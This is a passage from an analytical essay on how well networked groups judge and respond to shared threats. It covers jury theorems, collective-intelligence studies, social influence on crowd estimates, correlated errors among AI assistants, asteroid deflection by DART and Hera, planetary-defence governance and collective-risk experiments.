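Here C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* judges are right. Together the judges make an excellent court, even though each of them is still mediocre.

Now suppose the judges belong to five blocs of about twenty, and everyone in a bloc votes the same way, perhaps because they all read the same newspaper. Each bloc is still right 60% of the time. The court is right when at least three blocs are:

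P = 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

The group still has 101 people, but it is only as accurate as five independent people. Its accuracy falls from 98% to 68% entirely because its members are no longer independent.

Connection can also improve a group's verdicts by making each judge better informed. If reading the same newspaper raised everyone's accuracy from 60% to 70%, the five blocs would reach the right verdict about 84% of the time. This is much better than the 68% they would manage at the lower accuracy, but still worse than the result from 101 less-informed people who had never spoken to each other.

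The theorem also implies that if judges are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes a correct majority less likely. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, 101 independent judges produce a correct majority about 2% of the time. People tend to judge an unfamiliar threat by familiar ones, so a large crowd could be almost certain to misjudge it.

Besides voting, real groups argue, divide up the work and notice each other's mistakes, and some groups might be better at this than others.

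### A general factor of group performance

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number, general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. They recruited 699 people for two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours together on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations, and then played checkers against a computer. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people finished with an architectural design problem.

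Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. Woolley and colleagues used factor analysis, a way to find a few underlying scores that could account for many correlated results. One factor, which they called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation between groups in the first study and 44% in the second. The next factor accounted for no more than 20% in either study. A stricter extraction method reduced the figures for *c* to 31% and 35%.

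They also checked whether *c* simply measured the members' average intelligence. The correlation between the two was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the first study, *c* correlated at 0.52 with the group's result at checkers, while average intelligence correlated at 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance. Groups scored higher on *c* when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and when nobody dominated the conversation. Groups with more women also scored higher, mostly because the women did better on the eyes test.

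If this is right, it is good news for Yang and Sandberg, because it is easier to get people to interrupt less than to make them more intelligent. It matters even more to Williams, because he describes his platform in *Deducing the Properties Required by General Collective Intelligence Platforms* as one that significantly increases the *c* factor of groups.

*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) collected 14 studies with 19 separate samples and 1,359 groups. Woolley and her collaborators reproduced *c* in every attempt, while every attempt by other teams failed partly or completely. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone did anything wrong, because the teams used different tests and about 80% of the studies were too small to detect the correlations reliably. But *c* is not yet a safe basis for policy, since only its inventors have fully reproduced it.

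When Rowe and colleagues pooled the results, *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on later tasks. Members' average IQ correlated at only 0.06, but that figure comes from just five samples. Earlier reviews, covering many more studies, put the correlation between average IQ and group performance at 0.28. On those figures, testing each member's IQ before the group meets predicts its performance about as well as measuring *c*.

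Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley, were more favourable in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). They combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. It depended most on how the members worked together, then on their individual skill and on who was in the group. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) object in *High-performing teams* that Riedl and colleagues used only their own studies and left out other published tests, most of which disagreed. In Rowe and colleagues' own experiment, with 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the results better than one, but the sample is too small to settle the matter.

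How people treat each other probably affects how well they solve problems together, but nobody has established how much of this carries over from one kind of problem to another. Yang and Sandberg describe a consensus that social process matters more than individual skill, and say that some researchers consider group members' IQ negligible, but the evidence doesn't support claims this strong.

None of these groups had more than six members, so they are limited evidence about a planet. The ability to read emotions does seem to matter online too. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* found that it predicted collective intelligence equally well in groups that communicated by text and groups that met face to face. Equal speaking turns are harder to extend to large groups. If eight billion people each spoke for one second in turn, one round would take about 250 years. Large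 networks have to let some people reach many more listeners than others do, and Yang and Sandberg themselves say that the overwhelming influence of a few accounts on social media probably hinders collective intelligence.

### What happens when people see each other's guesses

A large network can collect everyone's estimates without any discussion and average them. If some people guess too high and others too low, their errors at least partly cancel. This is the "wisdom of crowds". The squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance, or spread, of their guesses. The group's average therefore gets worse if people's guesses become more alike without becoming more accurate.

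Suppose the right answer is 100, and two people guess 80 and 130. Their squared errors are 400 and 900, with an average of 650. Each guess is 25 away from their mean of 105, so the diversity is 25² = 625. The group's squared error is therefore 650 − 625 = 25, which matches the direct calculation, since 105 is 5 too high and 5² = 25.

If the two then see each other's guesses and both settle on 105, each is much closer to the truth than before, but the group's answer has not changed. An outsider is arguably worse off, because she now hears two people agree on the wrong number, whereas before she heard two guesses with the truth between them and knew from the disagreement to be careful.

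In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues observed much the same thing in 144 students in Zurich. The students sat in separate cubicles, in sessions of twelve, and answered six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. They gave five estimates for each question and earned money for getting close. For two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw every individual estimate.

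When the students could see what others had said, their estimates became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group's overall error barely changed. Lorenz and colleagues consider this a mild form of social influence, because no one was bullied and the payments did not reward conforming.

The averages shown to students in this experiment were not very helpful, though, because a few enormous guesses pulled them upwards. The first estimates of Switzerland's population density averaged 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. The geometric mean, which reduces the effect of extreme values, was much closer at 132. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean to judge the group but showed students the ordinary average because it is more familiar. This made the experiment a somewhat unfair test of social influence, since the number students saw could be fourteen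 times too high. Even so, the group's error declined slightly among students who saw the averages.

Other researchers were sceptical for a different reason. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) calls the result surprising, because a 2005 experiment had found that people estimated better after seeing statistics or arguments from others than after seeing nothing. Arguments can carry information that a number alone can't. For example, if a colleague tells you that Switzerland has about eight million people, you can rule out most of the absurd answers.

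Both sides may be right about different crowds. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that a network that concentrates influence in a few people can make a crowd more or less accurate, depending on how the first guesses are spread around the truth. For example, if most people start out wrong in the same direction, a prominent person who starts elsewhere may pull the crowd closer to the right answer, but if the crowd is already well centred on the truth, that person can only pull it away.

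Anyone designing a global brain would therefore need to know how the crowd's guesses relate to the truth before choosing the right network. They could learn this from past results for a recurring question, such as next month's rainfall, but not for a new kind of catastrophe, which has no past results.

There are ways to protect independence. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes paying more attention to people who hardly change their minds when they hear what others think. Some of them know the answer, although others are presumably stubborn. Yang and Sandberg mention schemes that reward people for being right when the majority is wrong. Ordinary rewards may have the opposite effect, according to *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*.

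Heylighen's learning web has no such protection, because each person who follows a link makes others more likely to follow it. Lorenz and colleagues cite an experiment with an online music market. Once listeners saw how often others had downloaded each song, almost any song of average quality could become a hit, so popularity was a less reliable guide to quality than it seemed.

### Networks that copy too quickly

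Designing a vaccine or a new kind of crop is a search, unlike the simpler task of estimating a number. You try something, see how well it works, change it, and look at what other people have tried. Faster communication ought to help, because nobody has to rediscover what someone else already knows.

The political scientist David Lazer and his colleague Allan Friedman challenged this in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). They simulated a population of agents all working on the same problem. In each round, an agent looked at the agents it was linked to and copied a solution if it was better than its own. Otherwise it changed one small part of its own solution and kept the change if it helped.

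In the simulation, well-connected populations did better on an easy problem, where every improvement leads towards the best answer, because good solutions spread quickly. On a hard problem, where small improvements can lead to a dead end, they were ahead at first, but poorly connected populations eventually found better solutions. Searching for a solution to a hard problem is like looking for the highest hill in fog by always walking uphill. Each walker stops on top of some hill, which is probably not the highest. If the walkers all have radios, they soon gather on the highest hill anyone has found so far and stop looking. If each can talk only to a neighbour or two, news of that hill travels slowly, and someone may find a higher one in the meantime.

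This matters for the response chain because some threats come with a deadline. If a disease destroys the wheat crop and farmers need a substitute by spring, it may be best for every laboratory to copy the leader. If the farmers have ten years, it would be safer to keep several laboratories working on ideas that currently look worse. A network that always spreads the best available answer as fast as possible would make that difficult.

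Simulated agents copy mechanically and people may not, but the first experiments with people also suggested that the best network depends on the problem. In *Propagation of Innovations in Networked Groups* (2008), Mason, Jones and Goldstone had people guess numbers and showed them their neighbours' scores. Networks with long-range links did better when the problem needed little exploration, and networks of local cliques did better when it needed more.

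Mason and Watts got a different result in *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012). They asked groups of 16 people to search a hidden landscape for the most valuable spot, and chose landscapes that should have favoured poorly connected groups. The well-connected groups still did better. People choose for themselves when to copy and when to explore, taking account of what the others are doing, rather than following Lazer and Friedman's rule exactly. The danger in the simulation is therefore real but not inevitable.

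Connecting everyone can hurt a group when a solution has to combine discoveries from different lines of work. Derex and Boyd, in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups* (2016), compared fully connected groups with partially connected groups of the same size. Members of the fully connected groups copied whoever was doing best, and soon they were all working on the same thing. The partially connected groups kept more variety, and some of them produced complex solutions that no fully connected group reached.

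Groups may solve problems best when their members see each other's work only some of the time. In *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence* (2018), Bernstein, Shore and Lazer gave groups of three the travelling salesperson problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of points. Some people always saw their partners' solutions, some never did, and some saw them only every few rounds. Constant contact raised the average quality of the solutions, but people who worked alone found the shortest route more often. Intermittent contact also raised the average, and people in that condition found the shortest route more often than those in constant contact.

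So people in the network need breaks from communicating, and perhaps some separation between groups. Self-organisation doesn't obviously provide either. Heylighen expects competition to keep removing friction, but these experiments suggest that some friction is useful.

### Groups that share an AI assistant

The same problem can arise with AI assistants, because people who all consult the same one are connected through it, even if they consult it privately and don't hear what anyone else thinks.

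If the 101 judges in the earlier example, who are each right 60% of the time, all follow an assistant that is right 80% of the time, each judge becomes more accurate but the court's accuracy falls from 98% to 80%. If only thirty follow the assistant and the other 71 vote independently, the majority is still right only about 81% of the time, because thirty votes together are nearly always enough to make the verdict wrong when the assistant is wrong. An assistant that was right 99% of the time would make the court more accurate, but the court would then hardly need the judges.

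Experiments have found both the benefit to individuals and the loss of variety. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems. Individuals with AI did as well as two-person teams without it. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI both groups produced a balanced mixture. This helps someone who has to work alone, but a company that brings two departments together can lose some of the variety it hoped to gain.

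Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch found in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025) that people who used the chatbot came up with ideas that were more alike than those of people who did not. When asked to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, several people using ChatGPT independently gave their toy the same name.

A group can survive a lack of original ideas for toys, but shared errors are a different problem. The evidence on them comes mainly from studies of AI systems rather than the people using them. Mistakes may not cancel out even if people use assistants from different companies, because different models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options,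 two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

They also found that the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones in that study, but the mistakes that remain may well be the ones they share. Shared mistakes would matter little for everyday questions, where the assistants are usually right and someone soon notices when they are not. But if people asked about a threat that nobody had seen before, millions could get the same wrong answer, each believing they had asked for a second opinion.

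## Asteroid defence: what can be done and what has to be decided

Assessing an asteroid threat avoids many of the difficulties of group judgement. The asteroid's path follows from gravity, and an astronomer who miscalculates it finds out when the asteroid does not appear where she expected. In NewsNation's *NASA simulates asteroid heading toward Earth in defense exercise*, Lindley Johnson, formerly NASA's planetary defence officer, calls a large impact potentially the only natural disaster that humanity can predict years ahead and prevent. If a networked civilisation can protect itself against global catastrophes at all, it should be able to prevent an asteroid impact.

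### Finding the asteroids

Near-Earth asteroids orbit the Sun on paths that come close to Earth's. If an asteroid more than a kilometre across hit Earth, it could ruin harvests around the world, and one of 140 metres could devastate a region. In 2011 NASA estimated that astronomers had found 93% of the kilometre-sized ones. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* puts the number larger than 140 metres at around 25,000, of which astronomers have found fewer than half.

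Finding an asteroid tells people whether it is a threat, though it doesn't change the asteroid's path. Suppose a kilometre-sized asteroid hits Earth once every 500,000 years on average, which is roughly the usual estimate. The chance of an impact in the next century is then 1 in 5,000. But none of the known asteroids of this size is on course to hit Earth in that time, so the danger comes only from the undiscovered 7%. That lowers the estimated chance to about 1 in 70,000. Observatories in many countries contributed measurements to a shared catalogue, so this is a success for the kind of network that Heylighen describes.

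Sky surveys still have some bad blind spots. Ordinary telescopes can't look close to the Sun, and in 2013 an undetected asteroid about 20 metres across came from that direction and exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. About 1,500 people were hurt, mostly by broken glass. Some asteroids are hard to see because they are as dark as coal. Long-period comets are a worse problem because they spend nearly all their time in the outer solar system and arrive fast. Astronomers discovered comet Siding Spring in January 2013, only 21 months before it passed very close to Mars.

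NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to deal with the first two problems. It will detect asteroids by their heat, which makes dark ones visible, and a six-metre sunshade will let it look much closer to the Sun. NASA (2026) announced in October that the sunshade was ready. The telescope is being assembled and tested in Utah, and Global Science's *Un nuovo ‘investigatore’ di asteroidi* gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date. It will then scan the sky for at least five years. On the ground, the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile released its first images in June 2025, after finding about 2,100 unknown asteroids in some ten hours of test observations. Only seven were near-Earth asteroids, but this was a promising start.

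In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of the asteroids larger than 140 metres by the end of 2020. If all goes well, the telescope designed for the job will launch almost seven years after that deadline. The delay was due more to a lack of money than a lack of knowledge, since astronomers knew years ago that an infrared telescope in space would help. Better communication among astronomers would not have found these asteroids without funding for a telescope that could see them.

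### Hitting one on purpose

On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART (Double Asteroid Redirection Test) into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither asteroid is a danger to Earth. DART weighed roughly half a tonne and hit at 6.1 kilometres per second, according to the European Space Agency's web page *Glimpses of Hera’s target asteroids inspire new science* (2024). The pair made a convenient target because astronomers can time Dimorphos's orbit around Didymos with telescopes, which is much easier than measuring a tiny change in an asteroid's path around the Sun.

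DART's minimum requirement, listed in *Effects of impact and target parameters* (2022), was to change Dimorphos's orbital period by 73 seconds. The period was 11 hours 55 minutes before the impact, and *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich, 2023) found that it fell by 33 minutes, give or take one minute. If Dimorphos had only absorbed the spacecraft's momentum, the change would have been about 7 minutes. The rest came from rock that the impact blasted off the surface, which pushed the asteroid in the opposite direction, much as exhaust pushes a rocket.

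We can work out the change in speed from the change in the orbit. For a small push along a nearly circular orbit, the percentage change in the orbital period is three times the percentage change in speed. Thirty-three minutes is 4.6% of the original period, so the speed changed by about 1.5%. Dimorphos was moving around Didymos at only about 17 centimetres per second, which means that DART slowed it by roughly 2.7 millimetres per second. (Slowing it made the orbit shorter because Dimorphos dropped closer to Didymos.)

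Engineers measure the extra push from the debris with β (beta), the momentum the asteroid gains divided by the momentum the spacecraft brings. *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos* (2023) explains that a β near 1 would mean the debris added little momentum, and a β above 2 would mean it added more than the spacecraft did. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) concludes that the debris did add more. The exact value of β depends on the mass of Dimorphos, which nobody had measured. If Dimorphos has a density of 2,400 kilograms per cubic metre, β is between 3 and 4, and a density a third lower would make β a third smaller.

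ESA sent another spacecraft, Hera, to find out. It reached the two asteroids in November 2026. Surprisingly, its first close images show that the crater extends across the whole width of Dimorphos and has flattened one face, while the rest looks much as it did before. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports that Dimorphos is also tumbling and that hundreds of boulders a few metres in size are orbiting in the system. Hera still has to measure the mass of Dimorphos to determine β. In January 2027 it is due to release two shoebox-sized satellites, which will study the inside of the asteroids, among other things.

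Michael Kueppers, Hera's mission scientist, told Reuters that people need this knowledge before they can use the technique on another asteroid (*New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft*, The Straits Times). That may be slightly overstated, since a government facing an impact in ten years would be unlikely to wait for perfect measurements, but a mission designed for the wrong β could fail.

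DART and Hera also weaken one objection to relying on a learning network. They show that society can practise on harmless asteroids, even though it may get only one chance to deflect a dangerous one. The practice was fairly cheap, at $330 million for DART and €360 million for Hera, according to Physics World's *European Space Agency launches Hera mission to investigate asteroid ‘crash-scene’*. It also required two space agencies with budgets and managers, and four years passed between DART's crash and the first close look at the damage.

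### How hard to push, and how early

A small push can be enough because its effect builds up over time. Suppose a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed by Δv along its direction of travel, and the asteroid was moving at speed *v* around the Sun. As with Dimorphos, the time it takes to complete an orbit changes by a fraction 3Δv/*v*. After a time *t*, the asteroid is therefore early or late by 3Δv × *t*/*v*. Multiplying by *v* turns this into a distance:

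shift ≈ 3 × Δv × *t*.

Earth's radius is 6,371 kilometres, and ten years is about 316 million seconds. To shift an asteroid by one Earth radius in ten years, we need

Δv ≈ 6,371,000 m ÷ (3 × 316,000,000 s) ≈ 0.0067 m/s,

or about 0.7 centimetres per second. This is 24 metres an hour. With one year left, the push has to be ten times as strong, about 7 centimetres per second. The rule is rough, particularly for short lead times, and a real mission would aim for a wider miss because Earth's gravity pulls passing asteroids in.

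The push that a spacecraft can give is

Δv = β × *m* × *U* ÷ *M*,

where *m* is the spacecraft's mass, *U* its speed at impact and *M* the asteroid's mass. Take a spacecraft like DART, a β of 3, and a round asteroid with a density of 2,400 kilograms per cubic metre. This is how many impacts it would take to shift the asteroid by one Earth radius:

| Asteroid's diameter | Asteroid's mass | Δv from one impact | Impacts needed 10 years ahead | Impacts needed 1 year ahead |
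|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 m | 3.4 million tonnes | 0.27 cm/s | 3 | 26 |
| 1 km | 1.3 billion tonnes | 0.0007 cm/s | about 920 | about 9,200 |

The larger asteroid is only seven times as wide but more than 360 times as heavy. Heavier and faster spacecraft would help. If each weighed ten tonnes and hit at 10 kilometres per second, nearly thirty could shift the kilometre-sized asteroid in ten years. Nobody has organised such a campaign, but it is at least imaginable.

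Large asteroids are the hardest to move, but they are also the easiest to find far in advance, and decades of warning would reduce the push required. This advantage would not apply to a large comet that appears only a year or two before impact.

When an asteroid is found with little warning, a nuclear explosion may be the only option. The usual plan is to detonate the device near the asteroid, so that the heat vaporises part of the surface and the escaping gas pushes the rest away. *Nuking An Asteroid on Short Notice Could Save Us* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes a study of two possible missions by researchers at the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology. NASA's exercises also include slower methods, such as firing an ion engine at the asteroid for months or years. Nobody has tried the nuclear or the ion-engine method on a real asteroid.

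### The asteroid 2024 YR4

In early 2025 the detection system raised its most serious alarm in 20 years, over the asteroid 2024 YR4. Discover's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032* reports that a NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024. The asteroid was about 60 metres across, large enough to destroy a city. The estimated chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1% on 27 January 2025 and reached 3.1% in February. Further observations then ruled out an impact.

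The chance rose before it fell to zero because better observations narrowed the range of places the asteroid might pass, and Earth was at first still within that range. Astronomers initially knew only that the asteroid would pass somewhere along a very long line. If that line were 1.2 million kilometres long and included Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, the chance of a hit would be about 1%, assuming every point was equally likely. If better observations shortened the line to 400,000 kilometres and Earth was still on it, the chance would rise to about 3%, even though nothing about the asteroid had changed. In about 97 out of 100 such cases, further observations would shorten the line until it no longer included Earth, and the chance would fall to zero.

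Once Earth was known to be safe from asteroid 2024 YR4, there was still a chance that it would hit the Moon. By June 2025 that chance had reached 4.3%, and the asteroid had become too faint for ordinary telescopes. Debris from an impact could have endangered astronauts and satellites. Most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to see the asteroid again, but Andy Rivkin of Johns Hopkins University and Julien de Wit of MIT realised that the James Webb Space Telescope might just be able to see it in February 2026, and they applied for time to try. Strickland (2026), in *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*, reports that they had to develop new ways of using the telescope's instruments. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports that the asteroid will pass the Moon at a distance of more than 20,000 kilometres.

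*Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that these observations rule out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least a century. It puts the asteroid's diameter at about 61 metres.

This is a good example of what proponents of the global brain have in mind. A telescope in Chile detected the asteroid, and observers elsewhere refined the estimate of its orbit. No central planner told Rivkin and de Wit to look for an opportunity that others had missed. Detection and understanding worked very well, but the remaining steps were never tested because the asteroid turned out to be harmless before anyone had to agree on a mission.

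A mission might have been possible. An asteroid of that size, with the density assumed above, would weigh about 285,000 tonnes, so one impact like DART's would change its speed by about 3 centimetres per second. An impact a little over two years before the predicted date would shift the asteroid by one Earth radius, provided it held together. Somebody would have had to order the spacecraft well before then.

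### Who can order a mission

Two UN-endorsed groups deal with asteroid threats. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) brings together observatories and scientists who calculate the risk. In the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), space agencies work out what could be done.

In 2018, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) set out three thresholds for responding to an asteroid threat. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues a warning when an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. SMPAG begins planning missions when an object larger than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. It recommends that governments start preparing on the ground when an object larger than 20 metres has more than a 10% chance of hitting Earth within 20 years.

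The International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first formal warning to the UN's space office two days after asteroid 2024 YR4's chance of hitting Earth passed 1%, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The asteroid was also large enough for the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group to start considering missions, but it never reached the threshold for preparations on the ground.

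Neither group can order a launch. SMPAG can recommend a mission, but UN member states decide whether to carry one out, which in practice means the few governments that can build the spacecraft. NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* concludes that the process for making this decision "remains unclear" and that nobody has discussed it adequately, in the United States or internationally.

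### An exercise with fourteen years' warning

That conclusion came from an exercise in April 2024, when about 95 people from NASA, other US agencies, the UN and foreign space agencies spent two days on an imaginary asteroid. It had a 72% chance of hitting Earth on 12 July 2038. It was probably 100 to 320 metres across, but could have been as small as 60 or as large as 800. The possible impact points ran from the South Pacific across North America and the Atlantic to Spain and Portugal, then along the coast of North Africa to Saudi Arabia. The asteroid was also too close to the Sun in the sky to be observed by telescope for the next seven months.

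The organisers estimated that an impact could affect anywhere between nobody and 20 million people, with an average of about 270,000. The participants considered three main responses:

- They could wait seven months for better observations.
- They could immediately start building a spacecraft to fly past the asteroid, for about $200–400 million.
- They could start building one that would stay beside the asteroid and study it, for $800 million to $1 billion. For another $200–300 million, it could also try to deflect the asteroid.

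Many participants wanted more information as soon as possible but doubted that anyone would fund a mission to get it until the danger was clearer, even though the mission would help make it clearer. The cost was not large for the stakes. With a 72% chance of affecting 270,000 people on average, the expected number affected is about 194,000. Even the most expensive version of the mission, at $1.3 billion, would cost less than $7,000 per person, although it might not succeed and not everyone affected would die.

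Waiting can make sense because new observations might rule out a collision with Earth, as they did with 2024 YR4, and a spacecraft designed too early might not suit the asteroid. But a flyby mission normally takes three years to build, and a mission that stays with the asteroid takes about five. Waiting also makes deflection harder. The 140-metre asteroid in the table would take three spacecraft impacts to deflect with ten years left, six with five years left and 13 with two years left.

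The participants also worried about keeping a programme going for fourteen years. The United States would hold four presidential elections before the asteroid arrived, and the public might tire of the warnings or believe false stories about them. Senior officials joined on the second day to discuss the recommended missions. According to the after-action report, their discussion was lively, but the organisers had to cut it short for lack of time.

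Nuclear deflection was another unresolved question. According to the report, there were concerns that it could violate international law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and a 1963 treaty, which China never signed, bans nuclear explosions in space. Most governments would probably waive these rules to prevent the end of civilisation, but they might not do so to avert a 5% chance of losing a medium-sized city in another country, especially if it meant letting a rival test a nuclear weapon in space.

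The countries at risk were even less prepared for the impact itself. IAWN coordinates warnings and SMPAG coordinates missions, but no international body coordinates evacuation and relief. Plans for earthquakes or hurricanes would be a useful start, but authorities may not know how large an area to evacuate. In a 2022 exercise described by SpaceNews, a small asteroid hit North Carolina six months after its discovery. NASA is preparing another exercise for a 2027 conference, about an object the size of the one that exploded over Siberia in 1908. *Учёные готовятся к повторению Тунгусского события* (2026) explains that an asteroid's effects are hard to predict even when its size and mass are known, because a loose pile of rubble may break up in the air while a lump of iron reaches the ground.

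### Moving the danger onto someone else

A push that is too weak to make an asteroid miss the Earth can still move the impact point. Suppose the asteroid in the 2024 exercise were heading for Texas. A spacecraft could try to move the impact point west across the Pacific and off the edge of the Earth, or east across the Atlantic and then over Spain and Egypt. A strong enough push in either direction would make the asteroid miss. But if an eastward push delivered only part of the planned change, the asteroid might hit Spain instead of Texas.

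A deflection mission could easily fall short of its target, because much of the push can come from debris thrown off by the impact. DART changed the orbit of Dimorphos by nearly five times as much as it would have without the debris. If a mission counted on a β (the total push divided by the push from the spacecraft alone) of 3 and got a β of 1, it would move the asteroid only a third as far as planned.

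Spain would therefore want a westward push, and a country in the Pacific might want an eastward one. The orbit might make one direction much easier than the other. The Spanish government could also reasonably object that its citizens had been in no danger before another country decided to protect Texas. If the asteroid's exact path were still uncertain, Spain might already be at some risk, and it would have to weigh that risk against the risk of a failed mission.

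Hitting an asteroid with spacecraft can also go wrong by breaking it up. РБК-Україна's *Симуляція катастрофи*, a Ukrainian news report, describes an exercise in which an asteroid up to 300 metres across was heading for Colorado. Space agencies built six spacecraft to hit it, but the asteroid broke up and a large fragment exploded over New York with a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Both places are in the United States, so the players did not have to explain to another country why the danger had moved there.

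### Whether one capable country is enough

The critics' argument about capability is strongest for asteroid defence because so much of the capability is real. They can accept everything that DART showed and still say that it protects nobody by itself. Someone has to pay for a survey that finds the asteroid early. A government then has to fund a spacecraft before it knows whether the asteroid will hit, and launch it while a push can still work. If any of these steps fails, knowing how to deflect asteroids makes Earth no safer.

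No second DART spacecraft is ready to launch, and the danger from an asteroid may become obvious only after the best time to act. This weakens the argument, sometimes made by proponents, that knowledge matters most because people will act once the danger is obvious. The missed deadline for finding 140-metre asteroids also counts against that argument. Congress had already agreed on the goal, and the United States could afford it, but the work was still years late. A known asteroid on a known date might prompt more action than a statistical risk, but participants in the 2024 exercise, which involved an imaginary asteroid with a 72% chance of hitting, were not confident that it would.

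The world doesn't have to agree on asteroid defence, because one capable country can act for everyone. This makes it much easier to provide than a public good that needs every country to contribute. The United States did not need anyone's permission to launch DART, which cost $330 million, a tiny part of the federal budget. If an asteroid threatened harvests worldwide, the United States would have an overwhelming reason to deflect it, even if it cared only about Americans and no other country contributed. China and Europe would have the same reason, so the chance that all three would do nothing is small.

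I think this reply, which would be rather lazy if applied to most global problems, is mostly right about large asteroids discovered decades ahead.

 It covers the case in which the deciding country is itself in danger and has time to prepare.

The argument from self-interest is less convincing for an asteroid of 140 metres. Once astronomers know roughly where it will land, most countries know that it will miss them. If the possible impact points all lay in central Africa, the countries in danger would have no spacecraft of their own, and would have to persuade another country to spend a billion dollars and accept the blame if the mission failed. Another country might well help, but out of generosity or for prestige rather than self-interest.

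Several capable countries can also interfere with each other's missions. Sending more than one spacecraft to fly past and take photographs does no harm, and the participants in the 2024 exercise wanted other countries to send their own. But two deflection missions could cancel out if one sped the asteroid up and the other slowed it down. Rivals might also distrust each other's intentions. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone who can steer an asteroid away from Earth could learn to steer one towards it.

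Countries could settle many of these questions now, including who pays, which way to push an asteroid and who compensates whom if a mission goes wrong. Agreement should be easier before astronomers find a dangerous one, because no government yet knows whether its own country will need help.

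## Experiments on groups that can avert a shared loss but have competing interests

A country that deflects an asteroid by itself protects everyone, even if the others contribute nothing. Averting most shared dangers takes many contributors, and economists study this problem with games played for real money. All the players want to avoid the loss, but each would rather somebody else paid to prevent it. The experiments on group judgement didn't have this conflict, because all the members wanted the right answer.

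### Six players and 120 euros

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave each member of a six-player group €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it held less, they lost all of that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, which they had known from the start. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

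| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | What each player keeps if everyone pays €20 | What each player keeps on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At 10% risk, the groups were right to miss the target, at least if they cared only about their average winnings. The failures at 90% risk are harder to justify, because paying would have left those players with five times as much on average as doing nothing.

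The players were not necessarily bad at arithmetic, because paying nothing can be rational. If you are playing at 90% risk and are sure that the other five will pay nothing, the most you can pay is €40, which leaves the group €80 short. Paying your fair share of €20 would only reduce your expected winnings from €4 to €2, since you would still have a 90% chance of losing the rest. Paying nothing is therefore the best choice for you and for anyone else who expects the same. A group of perfect reasoners with these expectations could pay nothing in all ten rounds without any of them making a mistake.

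They would need to be very pessimistic, though. Suppose you think that the others will either all pay their fair shares, with probability *q*, or all pay nothing. Keeping your money is worth €4 in both cases. Paying €20 is worth

20*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 18*q*,

which is more than €4 whenever *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. At 90% risk, a little trust is enough. At 50% risk, the same calculation gives 10 + 10*q* for paying and €20 for keeping your money, so paying is never better, even if you trust the others completely.

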